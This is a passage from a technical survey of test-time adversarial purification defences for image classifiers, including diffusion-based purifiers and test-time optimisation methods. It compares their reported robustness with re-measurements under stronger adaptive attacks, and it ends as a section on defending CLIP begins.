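where $\epsilon_a$ is the perturbation, $R = C_\delta\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}$ comes from the random noise and $P = C_s\gamma$ from the model's pull on the image. Both grow with $t^*$, because $\gamma$ increases with the amount of noise. $C_\delta$ depends on the number of colour values and $C_s$ on how strong the pull can be. This explains why $t^*$ should be small, but the bound is never below $\|\epsilon_a\|$, so it can't show that any of the perturbation has gone. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at 100 steps and 95% probability, $R$ alone is about 27, against 3.5 for the largest perturbation allowed.

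### The first results and the cost in time

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 test images, averaging gradients over 20 random runs. The last column gives the best adversarially trained network of the same type in their comparison, excluding those that used extra training data.

| Test and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
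| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure's advantage over adversarially trained networks was larger against types of perturbation they had not been trained on. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 70.0% under the usual ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The accuracy of a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations was 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% under the same three attacks.

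All of these gains depend on how accurately the attacker computed gradients through the reverse steps, and later attacks with more accurate gradients reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to about 46%. There was an earlier sign of this problem in Nie and colleagues' own experiments. When they replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could equally have weakened the attack.

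DiffPure is slow because every reverse step runs a large network. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed 100 reverse steps at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Nie and colleagues concede that its slowness rules out real-time use. Fewer steps may be enough, however. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured 91.80% clean and 41.41% robust accuracy with a single DDIM step. The full 100 DDPM steps gave 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy, a gain of about four points in robust accuracy.

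### Staying close to the input

Wang and colleagues' GDMP (2022) addresses the loss of detail. It adds only 36 steps of noise, removes it, and repeats this four times. At each reverse step it also nudges the image towards the input:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta - s\,\Sigma_\theta \nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_{adv,t}),\; \Sigma_\theta\big)$$

The model's usual estimate of the next image is $\mu_\theta$, with variance $\Sigma_\theta$. $D$ measures the distance to an equally noisy copy of the input, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. But under attack the input contains the perturbation, so the guidance pulls the image back towards the perturbation.

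Lee and Kim measured how guidance affects GDMP's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without guidance, clean accuracy was 87.70% and robust accuracy was 38.44%. Guidance by squared distance raised clean accuracy to 89.96% but lowered robust accuracy to 24.06%. With guidance by a measure of visual similarity, clean accuracy was 93.75% and robust accuracy was 6.88%. Under BPDA, the attack used in GDMP's original evaluation, robust accuracy barely changed, staying between 74% and 76% in all three cases.

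Repeated rounds of adding and removing noise resisted attacks better than guidance did. Lee and Kim's purifier uses eight rounds without guidance, with little noise in the first six and more in the last two. Under their attack, it reached 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. But it is slow. Nguyen and colleagues measured almost 47 seconds per ImageNet image.

### Training the purifier on attacked images

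An ordinary diffusion model has only seen noisy versions of clean images. Li and colleagues argue that noisy attacked images remain noticeably different at practical noise levels, which agrees with the calculation above. Their ADBM fine-tunes the model on images of the form

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + r_t\,\epsilon_a, \qquad r_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

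where $x_t$ is the clean image with the usual noise for step $t$, and $T$ is the step at which purification starts. At step $T$ the image contains the whole perturbation $\epsilon_a$. At step 50 of 100, about a quarter is left, and at step 0 there is none. The network learns to estimate the noise plus a share of the perturbation, so each reverse step should remove some of both.

Li and colleagues report that ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports lower robust accuracy for ADBM (32.35%) than for DiffPure (38.88%) under a different attack, DiffHammer, which concentrates on weaknesses that many random purifications of an image share.

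FlowPure, their own method, can do without noise altogether. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to supply the velocity that carries a point from one distribution to another. For each pair of attacked and clean images, the training path is the straight line

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_{adv} + t\,x_{clean}$$

and the target velocity is $x_{clean} - x_{adv}$. To purify an image, FlowPure follows the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps. A second version starts from images with Gaussian noise instead of attacked ones. It works much like DiffPure but along straighter paths, which the solver can follow accurately in fewer steps.

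Collaert and colleagues tested these methods with a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. The robust figures are averages over ten purifications of each image.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD, attacker unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, attacker knows the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.81% | 0.04% | not applicable |
| DiffPure | 88.70% | 85.69% | 38.88% |
| GDMP | 91.69% | 89.23% | 32.65% |
| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 32.35% |
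| FlowPure trained on PGD images | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure trained on noisy images (higher noise setting) | 89.25% | 86.06% | 42.27% |

The version trained on PGD images reverses the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, but fails once the attacker takes it into account. Collaert and colleagues consider the unaware attacker more realistic, and if the purifier is secret, the middle column may be the relevant one. But the methods rank in almost opposite orders in the two columns, so a defender can't use one to predict the other. Purification also lowers clean accuracy much more when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DiffPure lowered it from 80.73% to 52.90%.

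### Changing the noise itself

MANI-Pure varies the strength of the noise. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, observe that common attacks put most of their perturbation into high frequencies, the finest detail, where natural images have little energy. Their method splits the image's spectrum into bands, measures the average magnitude $M_i$ of each, and gives band $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0}$$

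Weak bands therefore get large weights. The constant $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights differ, and $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map $W$ with one entry per pixel, and the method multiplies ordinary Gaussian noise by this map.

This last step doesn't work as described. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same average power at every frequency, even when a map makes it stronger in some places than in others. The formula therefore changes how strong the noise is in each part of the picture, but doesn't concentrate it in high frequencies. A second component, FreqPure, does treat frequencies separately. During the reverse steps, it keeps the input's low-frequency magnitudes and holds the low-frequency phases, which encode where things are, close to the input's. An attacker who knows this has a reason to put the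 perturbation into low frequencies.

With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, as the classifier, MANI-Pure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.14% on clean images and 92.19% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 73.10% and 68.90%. The attacks were probably too weak to support these results. The evaluation used PGD with ten steps and ten random samples per step, and the standard version of AutoAttack, which is designed for static classifiers. In the same CIFAR-10 table, DiffPure's accuracy drops only from 86.52% on clean images to 85.55% under PGD, although stronger attacks reduced it to below 50% with other classifiers.

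Nguyen and colleagues' NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure. Its best starting noise level on CIFAR-10 was 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure, with the image at full contrast in both cases. This much noise hides the object as well as the perturbation. To recover the object, each early reverse step also moves the image part of the way towards a target, which is the input plus a random offset. The offset's length has a minimum and a maximum, so the targets form a ring around the input. The minimum is meant to keep the result from matching the attacked image exactly, as it tends to under GDMP's guidance.

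The noisy copy holds so little information that most of what the classifier learns about the object has to come from these corrections, and so from the attacked image. When Nguyen and colleagues left the corrections on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. They switch them off at a noise level of 0.585. The noise remaining at that point may matter more than the starting level of 16, although robust accuracy did rise with the starting level.

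NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, about a quarter of DiffPure's time. On CIFAR-10 it reached 59.52% under PGD with averaged gradients, nearly four points more than Lee and Kim's purifier. The ImageNet result is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-50 and call it a record, but they compare it with other purifiers' results from Lee and Kim's PGD tests. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against purifiers in Lee and Kim's experiments, so the two-point lead could come from the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which is different from removing perturbations.

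### Compression, randomness and geometry

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual account that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals was 1.08 for attacked images and 3.64 for purified ones. Purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Liu and Wei found the same increase in distance on ImageNet, with other samplers and with random perturbations.

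Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own random numbers. Liu and Wei took many slightly perturbed copies of one image, at a typical distance of 1.00 from their centre. When they purified every copy with the same random draws, that distance fell to 0.24. When the draws varied, it rose to 3.28. With any fixed set of draws, the purifier therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of an image somewhere else and shrinks it to about a quarter of its width.

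The compression protects the classifier because a smaller neighbourhood is less likely to extend into another class. A typical perturbation of 8/255 has the effect of one below 2/255, though many ordinary classifiers fail even at that size. When Liu and Wei attacked purifiers with the random draws held fixed, robust accuracy closely followed the compression. With DDPM sampling, 50 noising steps compressed neighbourhoods to 0.30 of their width and gave 8.6% robust accuracy, while 150 steps compressed them to 0.20 and gave 35.3%. Liu and Wei predicted 26.0% for 100 steps from the compression and the classifier's own tolerance of perturbations, and measured 23.7%. The reverse steps do most of the compressing, but unevenly. They shrink changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserve changes that lead to another natural-looking image, so attacks in some directions can still work.

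Geometry explains why adding noise doesn't by itself undo an adversarial perturbation. Liu and Wei rotated perturbations of fixed length from a random direction towards the adversarial one and recorded when an undefended classifier began to err. For most images the classifier switched abruptly from right to wrong, as would happen if the harmful directions formed a single broad cap on a sphere. Small random noise is nearly at right angles to the centre of such a cap, so it rarely carries an image out of it.

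The rest of the measured robustness comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the draws. With random draws, DiffPure-style purification had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD with averaged gradients. With the draws fixed and known to the attacker, it had 23.7%. Liu and Wei count only this 23.7% as genuine robustness. That is a stricter standard than the usual white-box test, and an attacker in practice may never learn the draws. They also predict that averaging over many more draws would bring the attack closer to the best direction and lower robust accuracy further. Li and colleagues' results show little sign of this so far, since doubling the number of draws from 20 to 40 lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy only from 45.83% to 45.64%.

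## Optimising the image to reverse the attack

PGD finds a perturbation by following the gradient of the classifier's loss uphill. A defender can run much the same procedure downhill, changing the incoming image in small steps so that the loss falls. If $x_a$ is the incoming image and $\delta$ the correction, the ideal purifier would solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} L(f(x_a+\delta),\, y)$$

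where $\varepsilon_d$ is the defender's own budget. With the correct label $y$ this works almost perfectly. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, moved CIFAR-10 training images downhill using their true labels. The robust accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on these images rose from 0.18% to 83.64% after three steps and to 100% after 20. But a defender who knew the true label wouldn't need a classifier.

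The defender therefore needs a substitute objective that does not require the label but can still be used to recover it. Researchers have tried four main substitutes, and each depends on a different assumption about attacked images.

### Self-supervised losses

A self-supervised task is one whose correct answer comes from the image itself. For example, a network can learn to tell whether someone has turned a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, assume that when a perturbation distorts the network's features enough to spoil the classification, it also spoils such a task. Their defence, SOAP, trains one network on both jobs at once. At inference it uses gradient descent on the self-supervised loss $L_{aux}$:

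$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon_d}\big(\delta - \gamma\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L_{aux}(x_a+\delta)\big)$$

This is PGD with the sign reversed and a different loss. SOAP takes five steps of size $\gamma = 4/255$ on CIFAR-10. The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget either, so SOAP repeats the procedure for several values of $\varepsilon_d$ and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss.

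The best version on CIFAR-10 used label consistency, which compares the network's outputs for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy:

$$L_{aux} = \|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2^2$$

A ResNet-18 with purification had 84.07% clean accuracy and 51.42% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. With purification switched off, the same network had 0.15% robust accuracy.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, make a similar assumption but leave the classifier as it is. They train a small extra network on its features, using clean images and a contrastive loss:

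$$L_s = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two copies of the same image, each randomly cropped and recoloured, the sum over $k$ includes copies of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when copies of one image resemble each other more than they resemble copies of other images. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier also raise this loss, even though they don't target it. Their defence adjusts the image over 40 steps to lower the loss again, keeping the adjustment within twice the attacker's budget.

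This raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which widens the gap between the best wrong score and the right one, accuracy rose from 60.90% to 63.83%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 rose from 28.52% to 31.32% under 20 steps of PGD.

Both groups considered an attacker who knows about the self-supervised loss. This attacker maximises

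$$L_{cls}(x_a, y) - \lambda L_s(x_a)$$

so that the image fools the classifier but gives the purifier little to correct. Mao and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 and found that the attack did best at 0, where it ignores the defence. They describe this as a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, because effort spent on the second term weakens the first. Shi and colleagues found no benefit from the combined objective either.

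But this attack restricts its search more than necessary, to images that already have a low self-supervised loss. The attacker only needs the classifier to misclassify the purifier's output. An image with a high loss also works if the purifier, in reducing that loss, turns it into another misclassified image. Finding such images requires running the purifier at every step of the attack, which optimising the combined objective doesn't involve.

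### The classifier's own confidence

A simpler substitute for the true label is the label that the classifier predicts. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, put a layer in front of the classifier that computes the predicted label $\hat y(x)$ and then changes the image to make the classifier more confident in it:

$$g(x) = f(x+\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\big(f(x+\zeta),\, \hat y(x)\big)$$

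In practice the layer takes two steps of 0.15 per colour value, so it can change each value by almost ten times the attacker's usual budget. It needs no training and no second network.

The method assumes that the classifier labels the incoming image correctly. This is usually true of clean images but false of successfully attacked ones. If the classifier gives an attacked image of a ship 55% for "frog" and 45% for "ship", the layer will push "frog" towards 100%. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the classifier also fools the defended version. They conclude that the classifier's own robustness is a lower bound for the defence. It is also an upper bound, because raising confidence in a label doesn't change the label. So, apart from rare numerical accidents, the layer doesn't change the true robust accuracy.

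The measured gains were nevertheless large. For a robust classifier trained with AWP, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 88.25%. An ordinary ResNet-18 went from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a black-box attack that estimated gradients from 10,000 queries. The layer does this by making the classifier almost completely confident nearly everywhere. The loss surface becomes so flat that an attack relying on gradients or confidence scores can't identify a direction that increases the loss.

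Alfarra and colleagues call full knowledge of the defence the "least realistic" setting, since commercial services usually conceal how their models work. The layer might help against an attacker who can only query such a service, if the attack uses the scores. It made no difference against RayS, the label-only attack from the first section.

### Moving away from every class

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, started from the observation that many attacks on adversarially trained classifiers are fragile, in that adding a little random noise to the attacked image often restores the right label. Square Attack, for instance, stops as soon as it succeeds, so its images tend to lie just past the decision boundary. For the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier they tested, random noise raised accuracy under Square Attack from 71.76% to 77.58%.

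Their Hedge Defense looks for a more effective change than noise. It starts from a random point near the incoming image and takes 20 uphill steps on the sum of the losses for all $C$ classes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} \sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x_a+\delta),\, c)$$

The class probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all fall at once. Wu and colleagues assume that adversarial training makes the loss for the true class change more slowly around an image than the losses for the false classes. Changing the image to raise the total loss across all classes should then lower the probability of the falsely predicted class first and leave the true class with the highest probability.

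The formula only partly supports this explanation. Differentiating the sum with respect to the raw score of class $j$ gives $C p_j - 1$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class. An uphill step therefore favours every class with a probability above $1/C$, and favours the leading class most. With two classes, a small step can only strengthen the current prediction, as the anti-adversary does. In Wu and colleagues' two-class example, the defence recovers the true label, but the example lowers the sum of two raw scores instead of using the actual method's cross-entropy loss. With ten classes, the true class may overtake the false one if both have probabilities above 10%, and the random start or a large step can also carry an image back over the decision boundary.

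On the same classifier, Hedge Defense raised accuracy from 71.76% to 83.30% under Square Attack, about twice the gain from noise, and from 66.16% to 72.66% under AutoAttack. The gain was much smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when an image counted as correct only if all nine attacks failed on it. On ImageNet at 4/255, a robust ResNet-101 improved from 33.18% to 38.54% under 100 steps of PGD. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gained almost nothing under AutoAttack, reaching 1.25% accuracy.

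All of these attacks targeted the classifier without the defence. Wu and colleagues chose this setting because, they argued, including the defence can make the attacks much weaker. But attacks also get weaker when a defence obfuscates gradients, so this is a reason to design a better attack. They also tried several attacks that took the defence into account and reported that it withstood them all.

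### Following a learned score

The fourth substitute uses the score, rather than the classifier, to find more probable images nearby. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of an image's probability density, so it points towards more typical images. A network can learn the score by denoising. If $\tilde x$ is a clean image $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, training makes $\tilde x + \sigma^2 s(\tilde x)$ as close to $x$ as possible, where $s$ is the learned score. A diffusion model's noise estimate is the same quantity on a different scale.

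Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, built their defence, ADP, on this a year before DiffPure. It adds noise once and then follows the score without any further randomness:

$$x_0 = x_a + \epsilon, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1})$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about eight times the attacker's largest change to any one value. The step size $\alpha_t$ adapts to how quickly the score changes near the current point. ADP repeats the process ten times with fresh noise, averages the predicted probabilities and returns the most probable class.

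Like PixelDefend, ADP assumes that a perturbation makes an image less probable and that the nearest more probable images have the right label. The search can also stop at the wrong image. *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that the score is zero at saddle points of the density as well as at its peaks, and that a learned score can have false zeros where the network is inaccurate. It proposes minimising the expected reconstruction error instead.

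ADP had 86.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.71% robust accuracy under 100 steps of BPDA with averaged gradients. A version without the noise scored 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries. An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information, so a black-box attack should never do better than the best white-box one. BPDA, which treated the whole purifier as the identity function, was evidently missing many perturbations, an early sign that this kind of test can overstate robustness. Yoon and colleagues presented the added noise as the remedy, since the noisy version scored 80.80% under SPSA.

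### Nine defences attacked again

The case study by Croce and colleagues covers these five methods and four others. AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, trains a discriminator to tell attacked images from clean ones, then adjusts the incoming image in ten steps to make the discriminator classify it as clean. Qian and colleagues also use a discriminator, but take a single step of up to twice the attacker's budget. The remaining two methods alter the network's internal signals instead of the image. Chen and colleagues add corrections at each layer to bring the signals closer to patterns typical of clean images, while Kang and colleagues add the differential-equation layer described in the first section.

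For each defence, Croce and colleagues looked for the attack best suited to its design, mostly using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used the published code and models where they could. They also evaluated the underlying static classifier on its own and compared its running time with the defence's. APGD in the table is AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD.

| Defence | Most effective attack | Reported | Re-measured | Static classifier | Inference time |
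|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation layer (Kang) | APGD, transferred from the static classifier | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Layer-by-layer corrections (Chen), at 2/255 | APGD with BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | APGD with BPDA and EOT, transferred | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP, label consistency | APGD with BPDA along the purifier's path | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
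| One-step discriminator (Qian) | APGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | APGD with BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal (Mao) | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | APGD with EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The budget is 8/255 in every row except the one for Chen and colleagues' defence. Their paper reported 50%, but the 34.5% in that row comes from repeating their original test on a newly trained network, because they had not released theirs. The figures for Hedge Defense are for a different base classifier from the one in Wu and colleagues' headline result.

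SOAP's published results already contained a warning sign. A single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 51.02%, slightly lower than the 51.42% under 20 steps of PGD, although many small steps should work better than one large one. Plain BPDA takes the gradient only at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from the final and all intermediate images, which pushes the whole purification path towards the wrong label. After 1,000 iterations of this attack, SOAP's accuracy was 3.7%.

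Attacking ADP does not require BPDA, because ADP consists of ordinary passes through two networks and an attacker can differentiate through all of it. Ten steps of APGD, each averaging gradients over 200 random runs, reduced its accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. Chen and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks on their defence were infeasible because its gradients were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues ran the defence to compute its corrections, then held them fixed and took the gradient of the final pass. With this rough approximation, the original 20-step attack reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it further.

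To test Hedge Defense, the evaluators built a copy that needed less computation because it took five steps instead of 20. They attacked the copy and applied the resulting perturbations to the full version. Qian and colleagues' defence was much less robust than reported, and so was its static classifier, whose accuracy fell from about 65% under a weaker attack to 7.7% under APGD.

The code for Mao and colleagues' defence takes the "other images" for the contrastive loss from the same batch as the image under attack, so the attacker can influence them. Croce and colleagues followed this set-up but used batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence. When they instead kept the other images separate and hidden from the attacker, the defence gave no gain over the static classifier, even against perturbations generated from the static classifier alone.

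None of the five defences built on a robust classifier improved on it, and four scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower, though the smaller losses may only reflect differences between the attacks. The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Three of them added between 3.7 and 5.6 points. The fourth, ADP, added 33.7 points to an ordinary classifier, but it still falls well short of the 44.04% that RobustBench gives for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. ADP also takes 176 times as long as its static classifier.

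### How a robust classifier makes a purifier look strong

Suppose an adversarially trained classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and 600 right under AutoAttack. A researcher saves AutoAttack's output and runs it through a purifier and then the same classifier. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever its attack fails or the classifier was already wrong, so 700 of the 1,000 supposedly attacked images are clean. The other 300 carry perturbations that may only just have crossed the decision boundary, because crossing it is enough for the attack to succeed.

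A purifier that only jitters the image will leave nearly all of the 600 correctly classified, and it may move 100 of the 300 back across the boundary. Robust accuracy appears to rise from 60% to almost 70%, but an attacker could undo the gain by pushing the images a little further past the boundary. The same test with an ordinary classifier would reveal the purifier's weakness. AutoAttack would succeed on every image the classifier had got right, so the only clean images in its output would be those the classifier had already misclassified.

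Hedge Defense's measured robust accuracy fell as the attacks became stronger. It was 69.2% against APGD's default output from the static classifier, and 65.9% when Croce and colleagues instead saved the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including those on which the attack had failed. Attacking the five-step copy as well lowered it to 61.0%, below the static classifier's 63.0%. Robust accuracy for Mao and colleagues' defence also fell, from 67.0% on transferred AutoAttack images to 63.9% on transferred APGD images and 58.4% when the attack included the purifier.

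A high accuracy can also mislead even when the attack has no flaw. The anti-adversary's 66.6% is the highest re-measured accuracy in the table, but all of it comes from the AWP training. The true robust accuracy is also lower, because AutoAttack had already reduced the static classifier to 60.53% and the same perturbations work against the layer. A purifier's contribution is its robust accuracy minus the static classifier's accuracy under an equally thorough attack.

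AID-purifier has the opposite problem, because its gain is real but its baseline is poor. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the static classifier had only 10.5% robust accuracy at 12/255. The purifier raised this to 62.0% under transferred perturbations, 29.1% under a direct attack and 25.0% under a longer direct attack. Some of the gain remained under direct attack, but standard adversarial training can give more than 40% on the same data.

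Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider such defences a promising area of research. A defence that can adapt to each image has more freedom than a fixed network, and test-time optimisation already helps with natural changes such as blur or bad weather. The failure of nine defences doesn't show that none can work. Croce and colleagues ask researchers to weigh gains against the computation required, and suggest that heavy computation might even become an advantage if it forced the attacker to do still more.

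### Opposite adversarial paths and the cost of attacking

Yeh and colleagues take up this suggestion. Their defence starts from the experiment at the beginning of this section, in which images moved downhill with the true label became almost impossible to attack. They use these improved images as training targets. From a clean image $x^0 = x$, they take $K$ steps in the direction opposite to an attack,

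$$x^k = \Pi\big(x^{k-1} - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla L(f(x^{k-1}), y)\big)$$

and train a purifier $g$ to turn the attacked image into the result:

$$\min_g \; \|g(x_{adv}) - x^K\|_1$$

This denoiser is trained to move the image deeper into the correct class than the clean original, to leave a margin for any perturbation that remains. An ordinary denoiser would be trained to recover the clean image, which may lie close to the decision boundary. The method needs true labels only during training.

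The purifier has to work out the direction from the attacked image, so part of the original problem remains. Yeh and colleagues applied the idea to DISCO, an existing purifier that predicts clean colour values from local features. Against PGD aimed only at the classifier, one opposite step raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.13% to 86.10%. Seven steps lowered it to 56.21%, whereas with true labels more steps had brought it close to 100%. Under BPDA, with a different classifier, robust accuracy rose from 47.37% to 56.34% with one step and 59.94% with three. DISCO is itself a neural network, so an attack that differentiates through it, like the one on ADP, would be a better test than BPDA.

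The full defence combines this purifier with a diffusion model. Each reverse step moves the image partly in the direction given by the diffusion model and partly towards the output of $g$. A further version uses two diffusion paths, explicitly to increase the computation an adaptive attack needs. The argument is that an attacker must then choose between an accurate attack that takes too long and one that needs less computation but often fails.

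A slow defence can help if the attacker has little time or needs to alter a great many images, but it slows the defender too. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step runs the defence 2,000 times, whether one run takes a millisecond or a minute, so making purification ten times slower makes both sides' work ten times slower. The defender has to purify every image that arrives, including all the clean ones, while the attacker does the extra work only for images worth attacking. To increase the attacker's work relative to the defender's, the defence would have to increase the number of runs an attack needs, and slowness alone doesn't do that.

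Attackers can also use shortcuts to reduce computation. The five-step copy of Hedge Defense needed about a quarter of the computation for each purification, and perturbations made against it still worked on the full version. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that DiffAttack, a later attack on diffusion purifiers, works through the reverse process in segments, so it can handle a much longer process than earlier attacks could. Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 attack iterations against SOAP, the slowest defence in the table, even though it needs about 110 forward and backward passes to purify one image, which makes at least 110,000 passes for the whole attack.

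## Defending CLIP at inference time

The classifiers in the previous sections mostly choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text, accepts whatever list its user writes. An image encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase. Training pulled the embeddings of matching images and phrases together. To sort an image $x$ into one of $k$ classes, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a ship", and CLIP computes a probability for each class, scaled so that all $k$ add up to 1:

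$$p_i \propto e^{\cos(f(x),\,t_i)/T}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's embedding, $t_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The constant $T$ is usually 0.01, which makes CLIP very sensitive to small changes in the cosines. Raising one by 0.03 multiplies the odds of that class by about 20.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 1.15%. When they fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using an adversarial training method called TeCoA, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose to 18.89% but clean accuracy fell to 34.89%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, so the encoder had specialised in its training images.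 Users choose their classes long after training, so a developer can't prepare for all of them. A defence that works at inference, with any list of prompts, would avoid both problems.

### Counterattacks and prompt tuning

Xing and colleagues' defence, TTC, relies on what they call false stability, meaning that a little random noise moves the embedding of a PGD-attacked image less than that of a clean one. By contrast, Wu and colleagues had found attacked images unusually fragile when they designed Hedge Defense. The findings may differ because some of Wu and colleagues' attacks stopped just past the decision boundary, while ten full steps of PGD can carry an image well beyond it.

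TTC adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. Otherwise it takes a few gradient steps to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

and adds a weighted average of the perturbations from all the steps, with the later ones counting most. Nothing in this objective points towards the right class. It only moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, add that the counterattack starts from the corrupted image and that an all-or-nothing threshold can't adapt to how badly the attack has corrupted it.

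Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adjust the prompt instead of the image. Their method makes many randomly altered copies of the image and tunes a few numbers that stand in for words of the prompt. Earlier prompt tuning minimised the entropy, or uncertainty, of the average prediction $\bar p$. That quantity splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

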